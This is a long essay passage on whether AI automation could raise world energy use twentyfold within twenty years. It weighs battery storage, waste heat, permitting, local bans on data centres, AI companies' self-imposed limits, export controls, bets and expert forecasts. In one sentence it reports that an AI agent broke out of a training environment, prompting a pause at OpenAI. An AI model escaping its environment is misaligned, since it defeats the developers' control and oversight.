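### Power at night

In the first essay, Binder modelled solar power with four hours of battery storage. A reader objected that this is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. Supplying a steady 380 terawatts through fourteen hours of darkness and weak sun would require about 19 exajoules of storage, equal to nearly twelve days of the world's present energy use.

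The later design uses iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. Iron ore is cheap and plentiful, and building these batteries takes only about a tenth as much material as building sealed batteries such as lithium-ion ones. But they return only about 55% of the electricity that goes in, compared with 85–90% for sealed batteries. A system that supplied power around the clock would need about a third more panels to make up for the losses.

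AI companies are already willing to pay the high price of this kind of storage because their computing is worth much more than the electricity it uses, the engineer Dharik Mallapragada explains in NYU's *Data Centers Embrace Weird, New Energy Storage*. Their purchases could help manufacturers bring the price down. But these purchases are weak evidence that steelworks could afford the storage, because energy makes up a much larger part of the cost of steel than of the cost of computing.

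Storage could greatly affect the growth rate. Binder's limit of 0.48 a year for present-day solar panels doesn't include batteries. At that limit, a growth rate of 0.15 would take about a third of the output available for expansion. If storage halved the limit to 0.24, the same growth would take nearly two-thirds, and people might not be willing to invest that much. Even if a twentyfold rise is possible, it may be affordable only if storage is cheap.

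Batteries sized for the night also don't cover winters or long cloudy spells. Builders could put most of the panels in deserts near the tropics, install more panels than they usually need, or keep some fuel-burning power stations in reserve. Factories could also stop at night, but their machines would then sit idle more than half the time. In Binder's fast-growing design with 1,000-kilometre power lines, doing without storage lengthens the doubling time from 16 to 23 days.

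### Where the heat would go

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. A twentyfold rise in energy use, to 380 terawatts, would release about 0.75 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put present waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre and the extra heating from human greenhouse gases at 2.7 watts. Waste heat would therefore be a little over a quarter as strong as the greenhouse heating so far.

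Balbi and Lingam estimate the warming from the balance between the heat the planet receives and the heat it radiates into space. For small amounts of waste heat, the formula is roughly

ΔT = T × Q / ((1 − A) × S)

Here T is the Earth's average temperature (288 degrees above absolute zero), Q is the waste heat per square metre, A is the share of sunlight the Earth reflects (0.3), and S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre). If Q is 0.75, the Earth warms by 0.23°C.

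This estimate is probably too low. Balbi and Lingam checked their formula against a 2009 climate model by Mark Flanner, which simulated waste heat in the United States and western Europe. The formula gave 0.36°C of warming, compared with 0.44–0.54°C in the model. The formula also leaves out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, which traps more heat. Greenhouse heating of 2.7 watts per square metre has come with about 1.4°C of warming, so in proportion 0.75 watts would bring about 0.4°C, and more as the oceans continued to warm. That would add seriously to climate change, but much less than the 3°C from burning coal.

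The heat would also be spread very unevenly. If people used all 380 terawatts on a tenth of the world's land, the heat released there would average about 25 watts per square metre. Waste heat already warms some large cities noticeably, and industrial regions would warm much more than the global average.

Solar power adds less heat than fuel or nuclear power because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. The only new heat comes from light that the panel absorbs but the ground would have reflected. In Balbi and Lingam's ideal case, panels reflect nothing and turn all the light into useful energy, so they add 30% as much heat as fuel would.

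Real panels do less well, because they absorb about five times as much energy as they turn into electricity. If 100 units of sunlight fall on bright desert sand, the sand reflects 35 of them. A panel in the same place reflects only 10, so the Earth absorbs 25 extra units, and the panel produces 20 units of electricity. On grassland that reflects 20 units, the Earth absorbs only 10 extra. To produce the same 20 units of electricity, a coal-fired power station releases about 49 units of heat and a nuclear plant about 60.

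Solar panels in a bright desert add about half as much heat as coal for the same electricity. But because of how statisticians count solar power, if panels on bright sand brought the official total to 380 terawatts, they would add slightly more heat than 380 terawatts of coal, though they would supply far more useful energy. Builders could reduce the heating by putting panels on darker ground or making other surfaces more reflective.

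Waste heat becomes a severe limit only at energy use much higher than a twentyfold rise would bring. Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications*, calculate that it would warm the Earth by 7°C at about 12,000 terawatts and by 12°C at about 22,000. A twentyfold rise reaches only 3% of 12,000 terawatts. The problem is also far off at ordinary growth rates. *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014) puts the warming at about 3°C within a few hundred years.

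Nachtrieb and Smith find that if energy use grew 15% a year, after about 60 years it would equal the energy of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and after 67 years waste heat would bring the surface to the boiling point of water. They assume a fixed growth rate, so this is more a warning about compound growth than a forecast. But it shows that growth fast enough to raise energy use twentyfold in twenty years could not last a human lifetime on Earth.

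### Why a thousandfold rise is a different question

Some of the best-known arguments about AI and energy concern a rise much larger than twentyfold. In the written dialogue *AI Timelines* (2023), the AI researchers Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil considered when humanity or its descendants would use 1,000 times as much energy as now. Kokotajlo expected this about four years after AI could replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs.

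A commenter on *AI Timelines* put the chance of a thousandfold rise in energy use within 10 to 20 years at less than 0.1%. The fastest doubling in the commenter's figures took 18 years, from 1960 to 1978. A medium-sized or large power station takes five to ten years to build, even without legal obstacles. At 1,000 times present use, known reserves of coal, oil and gas would run out in less than three months. Collecting that much energy from sunlight in space would take about 20 million square kilometres of panels.

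Others replied that this assumed an economy much like today's, and that superintelligent AI might design one that grew far faster, perhaps with fusion or with machines based on biology. One of them agreed that nothing like present industry could achieve a thousandfold rise within twenty years, but thought a million superintelligent AIs might do much better if a country cooperated with them.

The next table compares the two targets. The panel area and copper figures are for Binder's fast-growing design. The warming figures come from Balbi and Lingam's full formula and apply to energy from fuel or nuclear power.

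| | Twentyfold | Thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 380 terawatts | 19,000 terawatts |
| Growth a year, over 20 years | 16% | 41% |
| Area of panels | 9.5 million km² | 475 million km² |
| Copper for the power system | 340 million tonnes | 17,000 million tonnes |
| Waste heat per square metre | 0.75 watts | 37 watts |
| Warming from waste heat | about 0.2°C | about 11°C |

They differ more in how much energy they involve than in how fast its use grows. Growth of 41% a year corresponds to a rate of 0.35, which is below Binder's limit of 0.48 for an economy running on today's solar panels. But the panels needed for a thousandfold rise in energy use would cover more than three times the world's land area, or 93% of the Earth's entire surface. If the energy came from fusion instead, the waste heat would make much of the Earth too hot for people. Kokotajlo's forecast would almost certainly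 require most of the energy to be collected and used in space.

The commenter's objections are much weaker against a twentyfold rise. Coal could power the first few doublings, the solar panels would fit in the world's deserts, and the waste heat would be tolerable. The objection about construction times is still partly valid, but builders can finish a solar farm in a year or two once they have permits, and they can work on thousands of them at once.

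## Whether people would allow or want such growth

A twentyfold rise in energy use could require millions of square kilometres of solar panels, and people would have to let someone build them. Governments could refuse permission, AI companies could withhold the technology, or people could decide they already have enough. Binder doubts that any of this would stop an industrial explosion for long, because countries that held back would fall behind those that didn't.

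### Permits

In Bet On It, Caplan explains why he bet against explosive growth, calling political bottlenecks "especially insurmountable". He asks how output could more than double in a year when builders may wait a decade for permits. He thinks many small rules could strangle growth even without a ban on AI, as they strangled nuclear power. He also doubts that AI could talk officials into approving everything, because there is a limit to how persuasive anyone can be and officials could ask AI to help them resist.

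Long waits for new power plants are common. The two newest US nuclear reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, started operating in 2023 and 2024, about 15 years after their owner applied for a licence. The regulator took four of those years and construction took most of the rest, so permits explain only part of the delay. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a typical US power plant that opened in 2023 had applied for its grid connection nearly five years earlier. In 2008 the wait was under two years. The fastest companies can build a data centre in less than two years, so arranging its electricity can take longer than building it.

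Waits like these matter more when the economy is growing fast. If energy use grew 16% a year and every new power plant needed five years of approvals, the plants awaiting approval would have slightly more capacity than all the plants already running. With ten-year waits, they would have three and a half times the capacity of the running plants. Developers could in principle apply early enough, but officials would have to approve power plants for an economy several times bigger than the current one.

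Nuclear power also shows that a determined government can move quickly. France got less than a tenth of its electricity from nuclear plants in 1973 and about three-quarters by 1990. But its neighbours could reject nuclear power without losing much, because they could burn coal or gas instead. Whether some countries would likewise reject AI depends largely on how much they would lose by doing so.

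Erdil and Besiroglu think a society that blocked explosive growth would lose a great deal, and they judge regulation "unlikely" to block it. They expect AI regulation to be less like the regulation of nuclear energy than like nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. They accept that governments could restrict large training runs, require human supervision in courts and hospitals, or use copyright law to keep data from AI developers. The huge computing centres that AI needs make such rules easier to enforce, and a frightening accident could create support for them. But the rules would get harder to enforce as training became cheaper. Estimates for image-recognition software suggest that the computing needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months, which would mean a 13-fold to 100-fold reduction in five years.

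This is a good argument against relying on limits to AI training, but it doesn't fully answer Caplan, who worries about permission to build. A country could welcome AI and still take ten years to approve a power line. The summary of Binder's interview with Forethought mentions roughly annual doubling even under "heavy regulation". That rate seems reasonable if regulation only adds compliance costs, since Binder's data come from an economy that already had many rules. It is less convincing if officials refuse or delay projects.

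### The backlash against data centres

Many American communities are already refusing to host new data centres. Chang (2026) reports in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* that local governments have introduced more than 300 bans or pauses since 2023, the vast majority in 2026. By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction, according to Aton (2026) in *Coming to a county near you*. New York has paused the largest new data centres statewide.

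The effect on construction is harder to judge. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year, roughly as much as in all of 2025. Maine also came within one House vote of a statewide ban. In the second quarter the count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

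An audit by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggests that the bans are much weaker than they look. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that areas with bans or pauses contain about 21 gigawatts of planned data centres, but that the restrictions will probably delay only 2.3 gigawatts. Most of the restrictions don't apply to the planned sites, don't affect their permits or come at the wrong time. SemiAnalysis expects 38 gigawatts to come online in 2027, so the delayed projects amount to about 6% of the capacity expected that year.

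Data Center Watch counts any project that local opposition held up, while the audit counts only formal bans and pauses, and omits a pause in Texas. Neither count can include projects that developers never proposed. These may become more common, because some governments are restricting data centres before anyone has asked to build one, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026).

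So far, opposition has moved and delayed data centre projects without stopping the boom. But data centres take up little land. Solar panels for a twentyfold rise in energy use could cover an area bigger than the Sahara, which would give far more people a reason to object.

### Agreed limits on AI

AI companies could also slow the technology themselves. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that the leading companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

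Altman and Brockman suggest measuring AI by its perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. They would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what AI is doing. They don't say where this limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to a company that didn't.

The proposal might have little effect on energy use. Binder's growth rates require AI that can do human work, but not AI that is smarter than people. A limit set well above human ability would allow full automation without restricting the number of AI workers or robots. It would mainly slow the invention of better technology, and Binder's basic estimates don't assume any. But if people couldn't reliably monitor even human-level AI, the first limit might come before full automation and delay it.

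In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. In September, however, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after an AI agent broke out of a training environment. Constantin quotes the company as saying that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. The delay is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI, which then develops still better AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

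Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait between AI generations hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI might need six more generations once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would add only 12 weeks, and even waits of 60 to 90 days would add only a year to a year and a half.

Stronger restrictions could matter more. The AI evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times. If companies gave up that help completely, the pace of progress might roughly halve, and automation otherwise five years away could take ten. No leading company has offered to go that far. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) supports legal speed limits but calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable",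 partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Amodei promised in an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that even with a slowdown, "Progress will still seem fast".

### Who would want twenty times as much?

People might also lose interest in more output before energy use had risen twentyfold, since it has already levelled off in many rich countries.

Binder replies that most of the world is far from that point. Giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, not counting things that cheap production might make affordable, such as custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care. If energy use rose in proportion, at most one more doubling would have to come from something else to reach a twentyfold rise.

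That last doubling is large, though. Shared equally, 380 terawatts would give each person about 46 kilowatts, compared with about 9 for the average American today. The difference would be enough for each person to run 75 household robots drawing 500 watts each, or to fly alone in a mid-sized business jet for about 36 hours a year. If everyone took those flights, more than 30 million jets would be in the air at any moment. Noise and crowding could limit some luxuries well before people stopped wanting them.

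All this assumes that the output reaches people who want it. If a few companies or governments owned the machines, poor people's wishes would have little effect on what they made. Binder warns that governments might no longer need their citizens as taxpayers or soldiers, and so could ignore them, as some oil-rich states already do. Producers could then run out of customers for consumer goods even though billions of people were still poor.

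Growth could continue even if owners had everything they wanted, because they could reinvest the rest of their income. Erdil and Besiroglu note that automation could raise saving by concentrating wealth among people who already save a lot. It could also lower saving, because people have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer soon.

The saving formula used earlier, (r − ρ) / η, gives a rough idea of how strong this second effect would have to be to prevent a twentyfold rise in twenty years. The term η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At the earlier value of 1.5, doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to about a third. With r still at 0.59 and ρ at 0.1, η would have to be about 3.3 for growth to fall below the 0.15 a year that such a rise requires. Each doubling would then cut the value of an extra dollar to a tenth. The usual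 estimates of 1 to 2 are much lower, but they are based on people with ordinary incomes, and someone with 75 robots might be much closer to having enough.

Impatience could have the same effect. With η at 1.5, growth would fall below 0.15 if people valued next year's consumption about 30% less than this year's. Such impatience would be extreme in normal times, but perhaps not if people seriously feared that AI or war would soon kill them.

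Binder also has limited trust in this formula. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* gives no single forecast of saving, because an arms race could raise it greatly while attractive new products or fear of disaster could lower it. Binder tries a range of saving rates. Assuming round-the-clock work and no construction delays, utilities double in 2.4 years at the highest saving rates, and in under six years even if people consume 80% of output.

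An arms race could keep factories expanding after consumers had enough. The Soviet Union built up steelworks and weapons factories in the 1930s while many of its citizens went hungry, so a government can force growth that ordinary people wouldn't choose. But rivals can decide they have enough weapons. The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,000 in the mid-1980s and has since fallen to about 12,000. Drones and missile defences might be different, because the side with more of them could win a war.

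### Why competition might defeat restraint

Binder thinks attempts to restrain growth would fail because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere. If one US state banned the robots, they would end up in another. If the United States refused them and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. If both refused, they would have to stop every other country from accepting the profits, and Binder concludes that at least one would accept.

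The researcher Carl Shulman argues similarly in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* that countries that delayed would face rivals with economies 10, then 100, then 1,000 times as large as their own. He accepts that developed countries often restrict building, and that bans have raised housing prices in New York and San Francisco to several times the cost of construction. But places such as China and Dubai still build whole cities very quickly, and he expects more construction in permissive places as it becomes more profitable.

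The housing example supports both sides. San Francisco voters have resisted new housing for decades despite the enormous profits it would bring, which suggests that Caplan is right about places with strong local vetoes. But Dubai was able to grow without those voters' approval.

Davidson and MacAskill consider whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, they explain why having twice a rival's GDP could be worth a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. They also consider whether authoritarian governments might have an advantage, even if they developed AI more slowly. Such governments can more easily override local objections and make people save.

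History gives some reason to doubt that a richer country can always impose its will. The American economy was roughly twice the size of the Soviet one for much of the Cold War, but nuclear weapons prevented either side from dominating the other. South Korea's economy is now more than fifty times the size of North Korea's, yet the North hasn't adopted the South's economic system. A country can therefore refuse to join an industrial explosion and survive. That weakens the claim that everyone would have to take part, but one country's refusal wouldn't stop the leader from growing.

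The pressure to join would also be fairly weak at first. Binder points out that if production doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as one that starts later. But during the first doubling of electricity supply, which could take about four years, the same head start would give it only about 1.4 times as much. Governments could wait a few years to see what happened to the first country that tried.

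### How many holdouts would be enough?

World energy use could rise twentyfold even if only some countries allowed it, but their own energy use would have to rise far more than twentyfold. The table leaves out the time needed to convert their economies and assumes that energy use stays flat everywhere else.

| Share of today's energy use in the countries that say yes | Rise they would need | Years, doubling every year | Years, doubling every two years |
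|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20-fold | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| 50% | 39-fold | 5.3 | 11 |
| 15.6% (the United States) | about 120-fold | 6.9 | 14 |
| 1% | 1,900-fold | 11 | 22 |
| 0.1% | 19,000-fold | 14 | 28 |

One small country probably could not raise world energy use twentyfold by itself within twenty years, because it would need time to build its first factories. It would also run out of land. Even with the efficient solar panels in Binder's design, producing the extra 360 terawatts would take about 9 million square kilometres, almost the entire land area of the United States. A country acting alone would need other countries' deserts, a great deal of nuclear power, or so much coal that the damage to the climate would give other countries a strong reason to intervene.

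The claim that some country would allow explosive growth is a better argument for such growth somewhere than for a twentyfold rise in world energy use. That rise would probably require one very large country that allowed the growth and had access to land abroad, or several large countries that allowed it together.

The holdouts would need chips as well. At the central estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain, a country with 1% of the world's workers would need about 2 million AI chips to replace them all. Smugglers might supply some of those, but the country would need more every year as its economy grew. The most advanced chip factories all rely on machines from ASML, and most of these factories are in a handful of countries. If those countries cooperated, they could probably hold back a small holdout for years. China would be harder to hold back because it is building its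 own chip industry.

Governments have shown some willingness to control AI exports. According to Binder, the United States temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model days after its release. Amodei wants to keep export controls on China while cooperating with it on safety, and welcomes a new US–Chinese hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline makes cooperation between the two most important countries a little more plausible, though it is very far from an agreement to limit growth.

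From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to keep its industrial technology from rivals by banning skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. Erdil and Besiroglu report that smugglers took out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and that the government eventually gave up. This is good evidence that technology gets out despite export bans. But a skilled mechanic could rebuild a spinning machine from memory, and nobody could rebuild a modern chip factory that way. England was also using the machines itself, so the example doesn't show what would happen if the leading countries all limited their own use of a technology.

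Countries have restrained some technologies despite rivalry. Only nine have nuclear weapons, although many more could have built them. Most of the European Union has declined to grow genetically modified crops, while farmers in North and South America have planted them widely. In both cases, countries gave up fairly little by going without. Many countries without nuclear weapons had a powerful ally with them, and European farmers could still make a living. Erdil and Besiroglu know of no good evidence that governments could have stopped a technology as valuable as those of the Industrial Revolution, but they also point out that there have been very few such technologies to learn from.

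Competition makes permanent, worldwide restraint on growth unlikely after full automation, unless the leading governments fear AI enough to enforce it together. A delay of several years is much easier to imagine, since slow permitting, cautious AI companies or a few years of cooperation between large countries would be enough.

### How much delay a twenty-year deadline can absorb

Binder argues that if AGI might arrive in 2030 or 2050, it hardly matters whether businesses take a few more years to adopt it. That is true for predicting whether an industrial explosion will ever happen, but a few years could change whether energy use grows twentyfold within two decades.

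The table shows how long politics could delay the start of construction. It assumes that energy use would then take 9 to 12 years to reach twenty times today's level, as the earlier extrapolations from Binder's model suggest.

| Full automation arrives in | Delay the deadline can absorb, 9-year build-up | Delay it can absorb, 12-year build-up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| 5 years | 6 years | 3 years |
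| 8 years | 3 years | none |
| 10 years | 1 year | too late already |
| 12 years | too late already | too late already |

Slower growth would be a bigger obstacle to a twentyfold rise within two decades than a late start. If rules and objections halved the growth rate, the build-up would take 18 to 24 years instead of 9 to 12. Even if automation arrived in three years, the build-up would then need more than the 17 years left. This is the strongest version of Caplan's argument, because rules that slow every mine, power line and factory could halve growth without anyone deciding to stop it.

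Some delays could overlap with the wait for automation. Governments could approve sites and grid connections years in advance, and companies that expected automation would have good reason to apply early. But if companies waited to apply until AI could do the work, a five-year queue for a grid connection would use up most or all of the spare time, even if full automation arrived in five years.

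## Forecasts and bets on explosive growth

Estimating the probability of a twentyfold rise in energy use requires estimating when full automation would arrive and what would follow. Some people have bet money on these questions, and others have answered them in surveys.

### Three bets at four to one

Matthew Barnett wins the bet with Ted Sanders described earlier if either GWP or world primary energy passes the 130% mark before 2043. Sanders would then pay him what $4,000 invested in a US stock index fund in July 2023 is worth by that time. If neither happens, Barnett pays Sanders the value of $1,000 invested in the same way.

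Bryan Caplan, who thinks slow permits will prevent explosive growth, made a similar bet with Barnett that depends only on GWP. Caplan explains on Bet On It that they chose shares because $2,000 in cash would be trivial in 2043 if Barnett is right.

The third bet is much larger and ends sooner. Its terms, agreed in August 2026, appear in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if US output per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Otherwise Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho win. A rebound from a recession doesn't count, and the population includes only humans, even if official statistics someday include AI systems.

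| Bet | What counts as fast growth | Fast-growth stake | Opposing stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett against Sanders | World output or primary energy up 30%, before 2043 | $1,000 in shares | $4,000 in shares |
| Barnett against Caplan | World output up 30%, before 2043 | $500 in shares | $2,000 in shares |
| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen against Moll and Ho | US output per person up 15%, by the end of 2033 | $60,000 | $240,000 |

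The last row combines three separate bets. MacAskill staked $10,000 against $40,000 from Moll, while Albanie and Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Ho.

If one side stakes *a* and the other stakes *b*, the first side breaks even when its chance of winning is

a / (a + b)

For all three bets this is one in five, or 20%.

### Why the odds are not the bettors' beliefs

A bettor who cares only about the money should take the fast-growth side if they think its chance of winning is above 20%, whether 21% or 90%. Another of Caplan's bets on Bet On It had stakes of $5,000 and $1,000, and a reader wondered whether the odds meant that Caplan's opponent put the chance of winning between one in six and one in two. Only the lower limit follows from the odds.

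Barnett himself put the probability far above 20%. In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, he said he was 70–80% sure that AI as capable as people, and reasonably cheap to run, would lead to growth of more than 30% a year. After allowing for the time needed to develop such AI, he put the median date for that growth about 20 years away, or slightly more. If he saw an even chance of winning the bet, he would expect to gain $1.50 for each dollar he staked.

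Winnings would also be worth less after explosive growth, because people would be richer. With η at 1.5, as in the saving formula used earlier, an extra dollar is worth only 35% as much to someone whose income has doubled. If explosive growth doubled both sides' incomes, the break-even chance in the August bet would be 41% instead of 20%. The bet adjusts the stakes for inflation, but that doesn't correct for higher incomes. Stakes in shares help more, because shares would probably rise in a boom. If they doubled along with incomes, the break-even chance would be 26%.

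Other factors make the odds harder to interpret. MacAskill's winnings would go to charity, so his own future wealth matters less to him. Nobody has set money aside for the August bet, so the winners must trust the losers to pay. A disaster caused by AI could also leave nobody to collect. Some people bet mainly to show that they are serious. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* describes both sides as sincere but favors Moll's.

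### How close the bets come to a twentyfold rise

One year of 30% growth from today's level would add 180 exajoules to world energy use, nearly twice what the United States uses in a year. Energy use would still have to grow 15-fold after that to reach twenty times today's level, so Barnett could easily win his bet against Sanders without a twentyfold rise.

Barnett could also lose even if energy use was on course for a twentyfold rise, since steady growth of 16% a year would never meet the bet's condition. That is unlikely if automation comes late, because if energy use stayed flat for nine years, it would then have to grow by an average of 31% a year to rise twentyfold by the end of 2046. In that case, he would lose only if the fastest growth came after his deadline.

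The bet with Caplan covers only output, so it is less informative about energy. If energy use rises 0.7% for each 1% rise in output, 30% growth in GWP would raise energy use by about 20%. If it rises 0.4% for each 1%, the same growth would raise energy use by only 11%.

The August bet covers only the US, where a 15% rise in output per person would raise world energy use by less than 2%, assuming an elasticity of 0.7. A loss for MacAskill's side wouldn't rule out a twentyfold rise. If the build-up takes 9 to 12 years, full automation could arrive as late as 2034 to 2037, after the bet has ended.

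### When automation might arrive

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027", sharply shortened its forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

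Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and that AI causes perhaps 80% of the speedup. From this they calculate that AI is multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of reaching that multiplier by November below 4%. Several simple extrapolations also put the automation of AI research between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

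The dates are still very uncertain. METR would not be surprised by a total speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and its estimate covers only one company. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, barely changed the group's forecasts. The group's earlier predictions were somewhat too fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure later revised to 75%.

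White-collar work is also only part of full automation. If AI can do all white-collar work by the end of 2027 and robots need another five years to do the rest, 14 years would remain until the end of 2046, a little more than a build-up of 9 to 12 years would need.

In the 2025 Epoch AI podcast, Ege Erdil thought it would take about 35 years for economic growth to exceed 5% for a couple of years in a row, while Barnett thought it would take 10 to 15. Erdil argued that AI was improving quickly at mathematics but slowly at carrying out long plans and adapting when something went wrong. One Claude model needed about 72 hours to get through an early part of a Pokémon game, although it had probably been trained on many guides to the game.

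Erdil also thought that the skills nearly everyone has might be the hardest to automate, because evolution has had so long to refine them. Barnett suggested assembling flat-pack furniture as a test of such skills.

Developments since then have supported Barnett's view on computer work. By August 2026, as Binder noted, researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. In another 2025 podcast from Epoch AI, Yafah Edelman said she wouldn't be surprised if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, within five years. A proof made with AI followed in November 2026. Erdil had already argued that success in mathematics would do little for the economy, so the proof is weak evidence against him. AI's success at long programming tasks is stronger evidence, but it doesn't show when robots will be able to do most manual work.

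Edelman and Jaime Sevilla projected economic growth of 10% a year by 2035. They expected economists to find this absurdly high and people in AI to find it absurdly low. Twenty years of growth at that rate would raise output less than sevenfold.

People can also expect explosive growth but doubt that it will come soon. According to Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expected AGI in 2045 or later, after which the economy would double every year or two. Given those dates, they should have bet against a twentyfold rise by 2046.

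### What economists expect if AI progress is rapid

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the most detailed recent survey, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked what would happen to US growth if AI became extremely capable by 2030. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 "superforecasters" with excellent records and 401 members of the public.

In the survey's "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and matches them on cost and reliability. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance. The table shows median forecasts of yearly growth for 2045–2049. Each person also gave a low and a high estimate and thought growth had an 80% chance of falling between them. The last column shows the medians of those estimates.

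| Group | Growth overall | Growth if AI progress is rapid | Range if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Anyone who finds Binder's argument convincing would consider these numbers very low. Even if growth stayed at the economists' high estimate of 7% for twenty years, output would rise less than fourfold. With an elasticity of 0.7, energy use would rise about 2.6-fold.

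A summary of the survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, lists the economists' reasons. Many pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others expected shortages of energy and chips, or noted that no developed economy had ever sustained double-digit growth.

Karger and colleagues also find that the experts disagree more about the economic effects of advanced AI than about how fast AI will improve. That counts against the view that economists would expect explosive growth if they took AI progress seriously.

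The survey is weaker evidence about full automation. Its scenario has robots that can assist in any factory, not robots that can run every factory without people. The economists' historical examples all needed human workers too. When Karger and colleagues combined the answers into probability distributions, they capped growth at 10%, so the distributions don't show how likely the experts thought growth of 15% or 30% was. Only about 3% of the experts they invited completed the survey.

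Surveys also disagree about when AI will reach human level. Karger and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median date for AI outperforming people at all tasks was 2047. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a smaller group of AI forecasters, half of whom expected human-level AI by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Their median predictions for AI's ability to do AI research in 2025 were mostly accurate, which is a modest reason to take their dates seriously.

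### Forecasts of energy use itself

A few forecasts are directly about energy. In Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be humanity’s energy consumption?* (2024), 28 users of the forecasting site predicted 422,000 terawatt-hours, about 2.5 times what the world used in 2025. Binder's model gives a similar result, with electricity generation at about 2.8 times its starting level five years after AGI. If energy use stays flat until AGI arrives, the Metaculus forecast implies growth of about 20% a year afterwards. If that rate continued, energy use would reach twenty times its present level about 16 years after AGI.

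The forecasters were very uncertain. In an older version of the Metaculus forecast, which had 19 participants, the middle 50% of the probability ranged from 1.4 to almost 10 times present energy use.

Another question, Metaculus' *In what year will world energy consumption first exceed 130% of every prior year?*, used the same energy condition as the Barnett–Sanders bet. Its 39 forecasters put the chance of meeting that condition at 25% by the end of 2040 and 50% by 2082. By their estimate, the energy condition alone gave Barnett slightly favourable odds.

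In Metaculus' *What will be global direct primary energy consumption (in terawatt-hours) in 2100?* (2021), the median estimate from 14 people was 6.5 times present use, with a 25% chance of more than 18 times. They also gave a 13% chance of less than 6% of present use, presumably because of a catastrophe.

All these groups are small, and some of the forecasts predate much of AI's recent progress. On Metaculus, a larger group of 94 people gave a 14% chance that AI would use at least a tenth of the world's electricity before 2031. The IEA forecasts that all data centres together will use about 3% in 2030.

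Conventional energy outlooks project far lower growth. In nearly all the scenarios that Resources for the Future's *Global Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) compares, primary energy grows by well under 1% a year until 2050, and in four it falls. These outlooks and the Metaculus forecasts could both be right, the outlooks about a world without full automation and the forecasts about a world with AGI.

### What interest rates might reveal

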